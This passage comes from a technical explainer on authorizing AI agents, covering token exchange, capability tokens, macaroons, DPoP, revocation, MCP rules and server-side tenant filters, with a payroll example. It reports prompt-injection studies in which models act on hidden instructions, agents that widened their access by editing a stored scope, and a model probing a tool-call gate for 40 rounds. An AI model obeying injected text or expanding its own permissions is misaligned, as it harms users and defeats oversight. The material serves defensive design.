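The standard carries the names but doesn't apply the intersection rule. It leaves the decision to issue a token to each company's policy. A payroll server that checks only the actor's permissions will repeat the operating system's mistake at Tymshare. The standard also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling Dana's login may not cancel tokens that agents have already derived from it. Short token lifetimes limit the damage, and in one of the standard's examples the new token lasts a minute.

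A token can also record a longer chain. If Dana's request went through the reporting agent, the token would list the payroll agent as the current actor and the reporting agent as an earlier actor. But Jones and colleagues require the recipient to base its decision on the subject and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as "informational only".

This is useful because the reporting agent can pass on a salary request without having access to salaries itself. In the smart home, however, the untrusted search agent would be an earlier actor. SEAgent blocks the call because of that agent, but a lock service that followed the standard couldn't. It would have to base its decision on the task instead.

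### Current work at the IETF and NIST

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has received proposals to fill some of these gaps. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing standards provide the necessary components but lack a consistent way to represent an actor across token types, and a common way to classify actors and signal which features a service supports. A shared format would help when Dana's request crosses from one company's systems to another's. The document is an individual's draft, not a standard, and its first version, from April 2026, was set to expire on 1 November.

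The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on guidance for companies. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards apply to agents. Their topics include linking each agent to a specific user, and they asked the public how to handle delegated authority. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) counts more than 600 formal responses.

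In October, NIST followed with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), which sets out ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they give each agent its own identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. A company has to combine delegation, minimal permissions, a separate policy and deterministic access decisions to stop a confused deputy.

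These principles agree closely with the intersection rule, but they aren't yet implementation instructions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten, and it plans a practice guide with worked examples. The initial phase of the project proposed in February also excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it wouldn't cover a case like the homeowner's downloaded search agent.

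Better tokens won't help much if their permissions are too broad. NIST noted in August 2026 that companies can already issue narrow tokens for a single service, but that moving to a modern protocol doesn't automatically narrow access.

### When no user is present

Some agents run on a schedule or in response to an event, so there is no user whose permissions the server can look up. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes these autonomous agents from agents that act for a user and must stay within that user's permissions.

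Thakker recommends giving an agent that does a job for the business its own identity, with permissions limited to that job. In his example, an agent that sorts support tickets can read the queue but can change only the labels and the routing. For this kind of agent, the rule reduces to *A* ∩ *T*, and because *U* no longer restricts anything, the company has to keep *A* small.

Dana could exploit this exception by leaving her name out if the server treats every request without a user as a scheduled job. The server should accept a request as a scheduled job only if it comes with a credential that the company issues to the scheduler and keeps out of her reach. Dana might also schedule a task herself, such as a nightly export of salaries. That task has a user even though she is absent when it runs, so the server should apply her permissions and look them up each night in case she has lost a team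 since she created the task. Token exchange allows for such cases with refresh tokens, which let a program get new access after the original login has expired. These tokens are long-lived, so the company has to protect and revoke them with care.

Events may also let Dana start an agent. For example, if a new comment on a leave request starts one, she can write a comment to start it and supply part of its input. The company can limit what she gains by fixing the agent's possible actions in advance, so that no comment can add a salary change to them.

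### When a group shares one agent

Suppose Dana shares a chat channel with the payroll administrator and the payroll agent. The administrator asks the agent for the salary of someone on another manager's team. The server correctly applies the administrator's permissions, and the agent posts the answer in the channel, where Dana can read it.

To prevent this, the agent's software can restrict each reply to records that everyone in the channel may read. This is safe but often useless, since the agent couldn't show any salaries in a channel shared by two managers with no team in common. Sending the answer privately to the person who asked keeps the agent more useful.

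Dana's messages also stay in the agent's context while it works for the administrator, so they could steer it just as a comment on a leave request could. Ji and colleagues tested a similar attack by joining a guest's instruction to the homeowner's harmless request. They found it highly feasible even against a model trained to resist injection, although they gave no success rate. They concluded that users need separate contexts, which a shared channel lacks by design. For consequential actions, the company can start a fresh session that contains only the administrator's request.

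An agent's summary can also reveal data that the user may not read. Booth and colleagues ask how a company can determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether a user may see the result. Suppose Dana may read the salaries of the ten people on one of her teams, but not the department head's. If the agent tells her the average of all 11 salaries, she can multiply it by 11 and subtract the ten she may read to get the department head's salary. A check on the records in the agent's reply would find nothing wrong, because the reply contains no forbidden record.

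### When the agent needs more than its user

Tymshare's compiler had a good reason to write to STAT, a file its users had no reason to write to. A strict intersection of the compiler's and the user's permissions would have protected the billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording statistics. The payroll agent has the same problem if Dana wants to compare her team's average pay with the company's, because computing the company average requires all 1,000 salaries, including those she isn't allowed to see.

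The company can solve this by granting Dana an operation instead of access to the records behind it. It adds a tool that returns only the company average and includes that tool in *U*. The tool reads the salaries with its own permissions, using a fixed query that neither Dana nor the model can alter. The intersection rule still applies to her call. The company should also limit how often it updates the average. If it did so daily, Dana could compare the figures from before and after a single new employee joined and work out that person's salary.

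The company can let an agent propose a change but require approval before the change is made. Thakker suggests this for agents that manage computer infrastructure, whose proposals must go through the same review as a person's. Dana's agent could likewise submit a pay rise for approval by someone with the right to grant it.

These arrangements work when developers know in advance which operations need extra authority. Tymshare tried a more general solution, a system call that let a program switch between its own authority and its user's. The compiler could then write the statistics under its licence and the debugging output under the user's permissions. But Hardy reports that some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and that the method didn't extend easily to permissions other than file access. In an agent, letting the model choose between authorities would add a risk, because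 Dana could try to persuade it to choose the service account. Hardy preferred that the user give the compiler a capability, a single object that identifies the output file and authorizes the compiler to write to it.

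## Capability tokens

A capability is a reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. Hardy wanted Tymshare's users to give the compiler a capability instead of a file name, which anyone can type. A capability token is a capability in the form of data that programs can send over a network. It specifies a resource and the actions its holder may perform on it, and users can't forge the token.

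According to the history *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966. They designed a hypothetical operating system for computers that ran many people's programs at once. Each program had a list of capabilities, each of which pointed to an object, such as a section of memory, and stated the permitted kinds of access. To use an object, a program gave the position of a capability in its own list. The operating system managed the list, so a program couldn't add a capability itself.

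A program in this design could start a second program and copy a capability into the second program's list with specified access rights. In 1967, researchers at the University of Chicago began work on a machine with an instruction for copying a capability with fewer rights, but they never finished it. Attenuation means deriving a weaker capability from a stronger one before passing the weaker one on.

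### Access-control lists

Most systems instead keep an access-control list with each resource, naming the principals who may use it and what each may do. Suppose Dana manages teams 4, 5 and 6 at the payroll company, and another manager has team 9.

| | Team 5's salaries | Team 9's salaries |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | Read | Nothing |
| Payroll administrator | Read and change | Read and change |

Each column of this table is an access-control list and each row is a list of capabilities, so the two methods record the same permissions. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) disputes the common view that this makes them equivalent, because the table shows permissions at one moment and leaves out how programs use and change them.

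With an access-control list, the server combines the name of the resource with the identity of the requester, and these can come from different parties. At Tymshare, the user supplied the name of the billing file and the compiler supplied the permission to write to it. A capability keeps the name and the permission together, so whoever picks the resource must also have the right to use it. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority" and argue that no access-control list can provide it.

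Capability systems can also distinguish principals more finely than access-control lists. The lists usually name accounts, because administrators have to keep them up to date and accounts seldom change. A capability system can give each running program its own permissions, so two copies of the payroll agent, one working for Dana and one for the administrator, could hold different capabilities even under the same service account.

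### Why another agent's name gains nothing

Suppose the payroll server accepts only capability tokens. Dana asks for team 9's salaries and writes "payroll-admin" in every field that accepts text. The server allows the request only if

Genuine(token) and (resource, action) ∈ Grant(token)

where Grant(token) is the set of permissions the token carries. The formula contains no name for the requester, so the answer is the same whatever Dana calls herself. To read team 9's salaries, she needs a token that covers them.

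Names still matter when a server issues the token. If the payroll company's login service gave an administrator's token to anyone who typed an administrator's email address, Dana could type one and get a genuine token. The company still has to authenticate her, but it can do so once, in ordinary code, before any agent is involved.

An agent that holds several people's tokens may also use the wrong one. Miller and colleagues compare it to someone carrying a ring of keys, who can become a confused deputy by trying every key until the door opens, even if each key is for a different purpose. If the payroll agent tries the administrator's token when Dana's fails, Dana gets the administrator's access without naming anyone. As with token exchange, each session should use only its own user's tokens.

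### Three meanings of "capability"

Developers of agents use the word "capability" for three different things, and only the last is a capability in the sense used so far.

| Meaning | What it establishes | What Dana gains by changing or copying it |
|---|---|---|
| A skill that an agent advertises | Its publisher claims that the agent can do a kind of task | Perhaps some misdirected work, but no permission |
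| A tool that a model can see | The model can ask to use the tool | Little, because she can write the tool call herself |
| An unforgeable grant | The server will allow certain actions on a certain resource | Changing it makes it invalid, but a copy may work |

Letting a model see the tool for changing salaries doesn't determine whose salary the model may change. Visibility is easy to mistake for permission because hiding a tool often does prevent its use. If the company never connects its agent to the salary tool, the model can't call it.

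The same confusion exists in operating systems, some of which use the term "POSIX capabilities" for broad permissions, such as permission to change the owner of any file. Miller and colleagues distinguish these permissions from true capabilities because the permissions don't refer to particular files. A tool visible to the model is similarly broad, since it fixes the action but lets the model fill in the arguments.

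### An audit of agent frameworks

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), an independent security researcher, examined in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* whether popular agent software treats a tool's visibility to the model as permission to use it. He read the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He recorded the exact version of each and looked for a check that compares the values in a model's tool call with a policy and refuses the call if they violate it.

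None of the three made this check by default, although all of them let developers limit which tools an agent can use. LangChain finds the requested tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs the tool. Developers can add a human approval step. They can also attach functions that observe each call, but the functions' return values don't block it. LlamaIndex also finds the tool by name and passes it the model's arguments.

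With the Stripe toolkit, a developer can list the permitted actions and restrict the agent's key. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model chooses. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote server, which may make further checks.

Mellafe Zuvic then tested the gap in LangChain with a simulated merchant. He gave LangChain a prepared tool call that redirected the merchant's payouts to an unapproved account. Because he wrote the call himself, the result didn't depend on whether a model would fall for an attack. LangChain ran the call, and the simulated payout account changed. A test in LlamaIndex had the same result. He reports no such test for the Stripe toolkit, so that finding is based only on reading its code.

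He is right not to claim that he found vulnerabilities, because the developers of a general framework can't know which accounts a particular merchant has approved. Somebody at the merchant has to supply that policy. A developer who puts the check inside the tool, as Laise did for the medical assistant, is safe despite the framework's default. The audit doesn't measure how many developers forget the check.

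A companion test of 27 models measured how often they produce unauthorized calls. Mellafe Zuvic hid a harmful request in the material each model read and presented it as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the harmful action 60% of the time, and the 15 flagship models 19%. A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted it, although Gemini 3.1 Pro followed every false directive in the hotel experiment.

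### What the proposed check changes

Mellafe Zuvic proposes a program called ScopeGate that examines each tool call before it takes effect, using these rules in order:

1. The policy must list the tool.
2. Each restricted argument must have an approved value.
3. A payment must be an ordinary number between zero and a set maximum.
4. If the policy requires a request identifier, to prevent repeated payments, the call must come with one from a trusted source.
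5. ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a rule or causes an error.

No language model takes part in the decision. The company must also write the policy, including its first version, without input from a model. If a model drew up the list of approved accounts after reading an attacker's text, it could include the attacker's account.

ScopeGate refused the payout call that LangChain had run, because the account wasn't on the approved list. It also refused all 48 calls in a prepared set of evasions. The same set exposed a number-comparison bug in an earlier version that let an invalid payment amount through. In another test, the model GLM-5.2 tried to get past ScopeGate for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. All 29 of its unauthorized attempts failed.

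All ten legitimate calls in the main control test succeeded, but with so few calls, the true rate at which ScopeGate wrongly refuses them could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Mellafe Zuvic also tested his own software, using simulated payments.

The design assumes an attacker who can write what the model reads but can't change the agent program. Dana can replace that program, so ScopeGate would restrain her only if it ran somewhere she couldn't bypass. The published rules also attach the approved values to the tool, not to the user. The payroll agent's approved teams would therefore have to include every manager's teams, and Dana's request for team 9 would pass. To prevent this, the company would need a separate policy for each authenticated user.

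### How macaroons work

A company can also put the limits in the token. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents a token, called a macaroon, that anyone who holds it can restrict further without contacting the server that issued it. The paper calls each restriction a caveat.

Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that computes a short signature from a secret key and a message. Anyone with the key can check a signature by recomputing it. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the signature for a new message, and the signature doesn't reveal the key.

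The server starts with a secret root key *K* and a random identifier. It computes the first signature as

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

For each restriction *c*ᵢ, the next signature uses the previous one as its key:

*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ)

The macaroon contains the identifier, the restrictions and only the last signature. To verify it, the server recomputes the whole chain from *K* and compares the result with that signature. It then tests every restriction against the request, and Birgisson and colleagues require all of them to hold.

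### A ten-minute token for Dana

Suppose Dana logs in on the morning of her salary review, and the payroll server gives her a macaroon that lets her read her three teams' records until 17:00. At 10:00, her client derives a narrower macaroon from it for the agent.

| Added by | Content | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll server | Random identifier | *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier) |
| Payroll server | *c*₁: the team is 4, 5 or 6 | *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁) |
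| Payroll server | *c*₂: the action is reading | *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂) |
| Payroll server | *c*₃: the time is before 17:00 today | *s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, *c*₃) |
| Dana's client | *c*₄: the team is 5 | *s*₄ = HMAC(*s*₃, *c*₄) |
| Dana's client | *c*₅: the time is before 10:10 today | *s*₅ = HMAC(*s*₄, *c*₅) |

The client received *s*₃ as part of Dana's macaroon, so it can compute *s*₄ and *s*₅ without the root key. The client then gives the agent all five restrictions and *s*₅. The agent can now read team 5's ten records for ten minutes.

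To remove the ten-minute limit, the agent would need *s*₄, the signature from before the client added it. The agent has only *s*₅ and can't recover *s*₄ from it, because HMAC doesn't reveal its key. If the agent changes "10:10" to "11:10", the server computes a different final signature and rejects the macaroon. Guessing doesn't help either, since a 128-bit signature has 2¹²⁸ possible values.

The agent can add its own restriction to the macaroon, such as "the team is 9", but a request would then have to be for both team 5 and team 9, so the macaroon would permit nothing. Adding a restriction can never widen the permissions. In the hotel experiment, agents widened their access by editing a stored scope, and the same edit to a macaroon would invalidate it.

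Dana can still read teams 4 and 6 until 17:00, whatever her client gave the agent, because the client has the original macaroon ending in *s*₃. The restrictions her client adds protect her from the agent's mistakes and from text that other people plant in its context, but they don't protect the company from her. If the company wants to limit Dana to one team for ten minutes, the payroll server has to add all five restrictions before it sends her anything. She can't reach team 9 in either case, because she never receives *s*₀.

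This method takes so little computation that a server can issue a new macaroon for every task. Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for one HMAC, compared with 458 microseconds for a signature with RSA, a common public-key method.

The design that makes macaroons fast also means that only a service with the root key can verify them. Anyone with that key can also create macaroons with any permissions, so the payroll company can't safely give the key to the reporting agent for checking tokens. Public-key versions let others verify a token without being able to create one, but they are slower.

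Macaroons can also work with OAuth. In slides, Madden (2024) shows standard OAuth fields, such as the expiry time, serving as restrictions. He lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons. Without one, two companies that want to exchange macaroons have to agree on what each restriction means.

### When someone steals the token

A basic macaroon is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) warns that the server can't distinguish a thief with such a token from the legitimate client. Dana might find the administrator's token in a log, or ask the agent for it if the token is in the model's context window. She would then have the administrator's permissions without claiming to be anyone.

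Restrictions limit what a thief can do with a stolen token. The ten-minute macaroon would give access only to team 5's records, and only until 10:10. The administrator's tokens are more dangerous because some must allow changes to salaries.

Proof of possession makes a copied token useless by itself. The usual method for OAuth is DPoP, defined in the proposed internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023). The client creates a public and private key pair, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. With each request, the client also sends a fresh proof signed with the private key. If Dana copies the administrator's token from a log, she can't produce the proof without the private key. DPoP also lets a server detect a replay, in which an attacker resends a captured request.

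WorkOS's title is too optimistic for agents when it calls token theft under DPoP "a non-event". If the agent can read the file that holds the private key, Dana can ask it for the key as well as the token. The company can prevent this by keeping the key in a separate program that signs requests without revealing it. But even without the key, if Dana can persuade an agent that works for the administrator to request a pay change, the agent's software will add a valid proof. That proof shows the server that the right client sent the request, but not who wanted the change.

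Tying a token to a key also makes delegation harder. If the reporting agent passes its token to the payroll agent, the payroll agent can't use it without the key. Macaroons can avoid this problem. Birgisson and colleagues describe a restriction that requires a message signed with a specified private key. The reporting agent could start with a macaroon that isn't tied to any key and add a restriction requiring the payroll agent's signature before handing it over. Anyone who intercepted the restricted macaroon couldn't use it. The reporting agent would still hold the unrestricted original, which a thief could steal and use.

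### Taking a token back

Suppose Dana stops managing team 5 at 10:03. With an access-control list, an administrator deletes her entry and the server refuses her next request. With a capability token, Dana already holds the permission on her computer, and the company can't delete it from there.

Miller and colleagues argue that capabilities can be revoked. If Alice wants Bob to have temporary access to a resource, she gives him a capability to a forwarder, which passes his messages to the resource. When she switches the forwarder off, Bob still has his capability but can no longer use it to reach the resource, and neither can anyone he passed it to.

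This works in what they call an object-capability system, where the operating system or programming language controls how programs pass capabilities to one another. They accept that the objection holds when capabilities are like keys that people can copy freely, and that nobody can then confine a capability to a chosen group. Macaroons, which came later, are also copyable data, so a company that uses them has to build revocation separately.

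The simplest approach is to let tokens expire. The agent's macaroon stops working at 10:10, seven minutes after Dana loses the team, but her own macaroon works until 17:00. To cut her off sooner, the payroll server has to put a short time limit in the macaroons it issues to her. If it gave her ten-minute macaroons and she lost the team at a random moment, her current one would last another five minutes on average. The shorter limit may not reduce the damage much, because an agent can read ten salaries in a few seconds.

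To revoke macaroons faster, the payroll server must keep a record. It can store each macaroon's root key in a database under the macaroon's identifier. When an administrator deletes the entry, the server can no longer verify that macaroon or any macaroon derived from it, including the agent's, because they all begin with the same identifier. However, every server that checks macaroons needs access to an up-to-date copy of the database.

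Another approach uses a third-party caveat, a restriction that requires proof from another service. Birgisson and colleagues suggest it for checking that a user is still logged in:

1. Whoever adds the restriction creates a new key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the macaroon, one for the login service and one for the payroll server.
2. Before making a request, Dana's client asks the login service for proof that she is logged in.
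3. The login service decrypts its copy of the key, checks her login and uses the key to sign a proof, which may last only seconds.
4. The payroll server decrypts its own copy and uses it to verify the proof.

Once Dana logs out or the company ends her login, the login service stops issuing proofs for her macaroon, which fails when the last proof expires. But if the login service breaks down, nobody can get a proof, and all work that depends on one stops.

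*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard way for a client to cancel a token by telling the authorization server that the token is no longer needed. The request may also cancel other tokens from the same grant of access, according to the IETF's announcement of the standard, *RFC 7009 on OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (2013). This is useful when an honest client finishes its work, but Dana has no reason to cancel a token she wants to misuse.

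Some servers also accept a request to revoke a token without carrying it out. According to its documentation, the login server AuthHero doesn't store access tokens and so can't revoke them individually. If a client asks it to revoke one, it returns a success code, but the token keeps working until it expires. An administrator has to revoke the underlying session or the refresh token instead, which only prevents the client from getting new access tokens.

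*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way for a company's security software to request that an authorization server revoke all of a user's tokens and make the user log in again. It was an individual's draft, due to expire on 29 August 2026. Revoking all of Dana's tokens at the authorization server wouldn't stop Dana immediately if the payroll server checks only a token's signature and expiry time. The payroll server also needs a way to detect that the token is no longer valid.

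### Deciding what to grant

None of these mechanisms determines what Dana should be allowed to do. The payroll server put teams 4, 5 and 6 in her macaroon because a record lists her as their manager. If someone adds team 9 to that record by mistake, the server will issue a genuine token for team 9, and every later check will succeed. A company that adopts capability tokens therefore still needs something like an access-control list to decide which tokens to issue.

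Someone also has to choose the restrictions for each task. Attenuation makes it safer to let a model do part of this. If the model starts from Dana's macaroon and picks the wrong team, it can only pick from Dana's three, so she gains no additional access by influencing the choice. If it starts from the service account's token, which covers all 1,000 employees, the same mistake could give Dana access to another manager's team. The order in which restrictions are applied matters more than the model's accuracy, so the company should have ordinary code apply Dana's entitlement before the model narrows the result.

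Restrictions can also become outdated when a service changes. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a storage service that initially allows only reading, so nobody thinks to restrict its tokens to reading. If the service later adds deletion, the old tokens could permit that too. They recommend that the service allow the new operation only through new tokens.

Access-control lists still have one practical advantage, which is that an auditor can find out who can read team 5's salaries by looking at team 5's list. With copyable tokens, the company can record every token it issues but can't tell who has received a copy or a narrower version. Tying tokens to keys helps because the record then shows which key each token requires, but a key's owner can still make requests for somebody else.

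## Checks enforced on the server

A capability token restrains Dana only if the payroll server checks it on every request she makes. Saltzer and Schroeder called this requirement complete mediation in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They considered it the main foundation of a protection system.

The rule covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal use, and it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. It also makes reusing stored decisions suspect. If the payroll server decides at 10:00 that Dana may read team 5's salaries and reuses that decision to save time, it will keep showing her the salaries after she loses permission at 10:03. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore want a system to update its stored decisions whenever permissions change.

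They also recommend denying access by default and listing what to allow. A mistake in such a list usually blocks someone who should have access, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets in someone who should be blocked, possibly without anyone noticing.

### Checks on Dana's side

Dana can replace the official client, and the model may not follow the prompt, so the payroll company can't rely on a check in either place. It could instead put the check in the agent program.

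A check in the agent's own process is more reliable, because it can be ordinary code, which persuasive wording does not affect. But anyone who can alter the process or its settings can remove the check, including Dana if the agent runs on her computer. Even on the company's computer, an agent that can run commands may be able to edit the file containing its rules, much as agents edited their scope in the hotel experiment.

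Kodathala argues that authorization therefore belongs in a separate trust domain, on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. He hasn't compared his system with an in-process defence on the same tests, so the case for moving the check rests on reasoning alone. That reasoning is enough to justify the move against Dana, but a well-written check inside the process might work just as well against an outsider who can only plant text.

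### One call from token to log

Suppose Dana asks for the salaries of team 9, which reports to another manager, and signs her message "payroll-admin". The payroll server could handle the resulting tool call in this order.

| Step | What the server does | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Token verification | Checks the signature, the expiry time and the service the token is for | Missing, forged and expired tokens, and tokens for other services |
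| Identity binding | Takes the user from the token and ignores names anywhere else | A call that uses another user's session |
| Permission check | Looks up whether this user and agent may use the tool | Dana's attempts to change a salary |
| Argument check | Compares each value with the user's entitlement and the task | Team 9, and values in the wrong form |
| Execution | Runs a fixed query that includes a filter for the permitted teams | A query without the filter |
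| Logging | Records the user, the agent, the call and the decision | A salary change that it can't record |

Dana's token is genuine, so her call passes the first step. The server then identifies her as Dana, and "payroll-admin" has no effect. Managers may read salaries, so she passes the permission check too. The argument check rejects the call because team 9 isn't in her entitlement.

The server has to verify the token before using its contents, since an unverified token is only another claimed identity. It has to identify the user before checking the arguments, because the same team number is acceptable from one manager and not from another. It should log refusals as well as successes, or Dana could try every team in the company with no record of the failed attempts.

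Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specifies error code 401 for a missing or invalid token and 403 for insufficient permissions. When a token lacks a permission, the server should also name the permissions the call needs, so that the client can request a new token that includes them. Dana would then know which permissions to request. This does no harm if the authorization server grants only the permissions she is entitled to, but it would help her a great deal if that server granted whatever a client requested.

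The same specification requires the client to send its token with every HTTP request. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, servers under the 2026 edition of MCP also process each request independently, without tracking a session. Both rules suit complete mediation, because a server that keeps no state from earlier calls can't approve a later one based on them.

### Tokens for other services

A server can receive a genuine token that was issued for a different server. Suppose Dana runs a tool server that books meeting rooms, and the payroll administrator connects an agent to it. Dana's server now receives the administrator's token with every request. If the payroll server checks only that the company's login service signed the token, Dana can send the token to the payroll server and act as the administrator.

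To prevent this, the Model Context Protocol requires a server to accept only tokens issued specifically for it. When a client requests a token, it names the server the token is for, and the authorization server records that name in the token as its audience. The payroll server would see the room-booking server's name in Dana's stolen token and reject the token. This protection works only if the authorization server supports the feature, but clients must name the server even if it doesn't.

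Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a tool server that calls another service from passing on the token it received from the client. The tool server needs a separate token from the other service's own authorization server. The payroll server must not send Dana's token to the company's bank, and a bank that follows the audience rule wouldn't accept it.

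If the separate token identifies only the payroll server, the confused deputy problem returns, so the payroll server may still need token exchange to get a token that also identifies Dana.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes another confused deputy problem, in which a tool server connects many clients to an outside service under a single client identifier. If the administrator has already consented to that identifier, the outside service may store the consent and skip the prompt when a malicious client connects under the same identifier. The malicious client can then obtain an authorization code that the administrator did not intend to grant. The tool server must therefore ask for the user's consent separately for each client that registered itself.

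These rules don't apply to every server. Authorization is optional in MCP, and a tool server that runs on its client's machine and exchanges text directly with the client should instead take its credentials from that machine's environment. Dana controls that environment if the machine is Dana's. WorkOS reports that many developers still leave out the audience check, which has been required for more than a year.

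### Five invariants

Once a server has a valid token, it still has to keep each user's requests within that user's entitlement. Baig and colleagues built their hotel server around five invariants, properties meant to hold whatever the agent does:

1. **Interface invariance.** No tool has an argument that selects a tenant.
2. **Context binding.** The user's entitlement comes only from a token with a verified signature.
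3. **Enforcement relocation.** A layer below the tools adds the tenant filter, so no tool can send a query without it.
4. **Transitive scope closure.** The filter covers every table in a query that holds tenants' data, not only the main one.
5. **Egress minimization.** All results leave through one function, which masks personal data that the work doesn't require.

The first of these has an exception for tasks that concern one of several hotels. The agent chooses from a list of the user's hotels, and the server checks the choice. The hotel is another validated identifier, so the agent can still pick any hotel the user may access.

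For context binding, the company's proxy deletes every identity header before a request reaches the application. When reading the token, an early version of the server accepted digits from other scripts in group names and converted them to ordinary numbers, so two names that looked different to an administrator could give access to the same hotel. The server now rejects names containing those digits.

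Moving checks to the server addresses the risk that developers forget them. If each of *n* tools has to filter each of *m* tables, developers can forget the filter in up to *n* × *m* places, and a forgotten filter leaks data without causing an error.

Developers can also miss a leak in a query that has a filter. Suppose a tool lists one hotel's bookings and looks up each guest's details in a second table. The filter applies only to the bookings, and a returning guest's record may belong to another hotel. In the worst case that Baig and colleagues found, 15.72% of rows pointed to another tenant's record, and every such record they inspected contained a name and a telephone number. Another link from the same table pointed to another tenant's record in only 0.0014% of rows. A developer could hardly have guessed which link was dangerous, so the server filters both tables every time.

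The output function masks telephone numbers and email addresses and reduces dates of birth to a year. It leaves guests' names visible because reception staff need them. In a sample of 500 real records, it masked every telephone number and shortened every date of birth. But it recognises personal data by column name, so it would miss a telephone number in a column called "notes".

### The argument for confinement

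Baig and colleagues want the server to confine a user *p* to E(*p*), whatever sequence of tool calls *σ* the agent makes. In terms of the earlier formula, the goal is

Rows(*σ*) ⊆ Reachable(*p*)

Their argument has three steps:

1. No argument in *σ* names a tenant, so the scope that the server applies doesn't depend on *σ*.
2. The scope comes only from the verified token, so it equals E(*p*). Forged headers change nothing, and an attacker's own token carries only the attacker's own entitlement.
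3. Every query filters every table it uses by E(*p*), so every record returned belongs to a tenant in E(*p*).

This argument doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so it holds even if the model obeys Dana completely. The server's check limits Dana to her 30 records, but not to the ten she needs today. To limit her agent to team 5, the login service would have to issue a token that lists only team 5.

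The conclusion depends on four assumptions.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Complete mediation: all data leaves through the query layer and the output function | A developer opens another connection to the database |
| Correct entitlements: the login service's records match what the company intends | An administrator assigns Dana the wrong team |
| Scope integrity: nothing changes the scope after the server sets it on a database connection | Injected database commands overwrite it |
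| No reuse of session state: a connection that carries one user's scope never serves another user | The server shares connections to save time |

The hotel company doesn't fully meet the assumption of scope integrity because its database, MySQL, stores the scope in a variable that the application's account can change at any time. Some other databases can lock the value until the connection closes.

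Baig and colleagues offer tests and an analysis of the source code, but say they haven't produced a machine-checked proof. The analysis found that every tool in the version they examined reaches the database through the query layer, though adding even one tool could make that false.

### What a bypass yields

The company can put the filter in the database itself or in a single module of its application. In the database version, the application's account can read only views, not the underlying tables. These views are stored queries that look like tables, and each one includes the filter. In the module version, the account can read everything, but the module accepts only query objects from a builder that always adds the filter.

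| | Filter in the database | Filter in one application module |
|---|---|---|
| A developer forgets the filter | Impossible, because the view contains it | The program stops with an error |
| Code reaches the database by another route | The database refuses | The code can read every tenant's records |
| Changes to the database | A view for each table, and restricted accounts | None |

Putting the filter in either the database or a module fixes the common mistake, but only the database filter also limits the harm from the rarer one. Suppose a payroll developer writes a reporting tool that opens its own connection with the server's credential. If the filter is in the database, the tool fails the first time anyone runs it, but if the filter is in a module, the tool works and Dana can use it to read all 1,000 salaries.

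Baig and colleagues' software won't start until an operator chooses one of the two designs. The hotel company runs the module version because it doesn't yet have approval to change the production database. The researchers have seen the stronger design, in which the database itself refuses a bypass, work only on a local copy.

### Forged credentials

Baig and colleagues also sent seven kinds of bad request to the live server, which rejected them all with code 401. One had no token, one claimed an identity only in a header, and one carried a malformed or expired token. In the other four, the token had a widened entitlement, no signature, a corrupted signature, or an added grant for the whole portfolio of hotels.

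The seven results are good evidence that the server verifies signatures and doesn't merely read a token's contents. But the researchers never sent a valid token, and a server that rejected every request would have produced the same results.

Separate tests covered the later stages. They fed one real user's entitlement to the parser and the query builder and queried every permitted table. No query returned another tenant's records. An empty entitlement returned nothing, and an unrelated one returned only its own records, so these stages can return permitted records as well as withhold others. No test followed an accepted token through the whole server.

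### What the checks cost

To avoid reusing session state, the hotel server opens a new database connection for every request. Opening the connection took a median of 512 milliseconds and setting the user's scope took another 126, for a total of 638 milliseconds per request. A typical query with the filter took about 30 milliseconds. The measured connections ran through a virtual private network, so a server next to its database would connect much faster.

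Baig and colleagues retract their earlier claim, which they made without measurements, that this overhead is negligible. A server could instead keep a pool of open connections and reset the scope each time it hands one out. They decided against this because a failed reset would silently show one user's records to another, but they now think they should reconsider.

The filter also takes time. For a user with three hotels, the module's query took a median of 452 milliseconds, compared with 65 for a plain filter on the same table. Most of the difference came from a condition that hides deleted records, for which the database had no suitable index. Adding one would probably remove most of this delay, but the researchers couldn't do so on their read-only copy.

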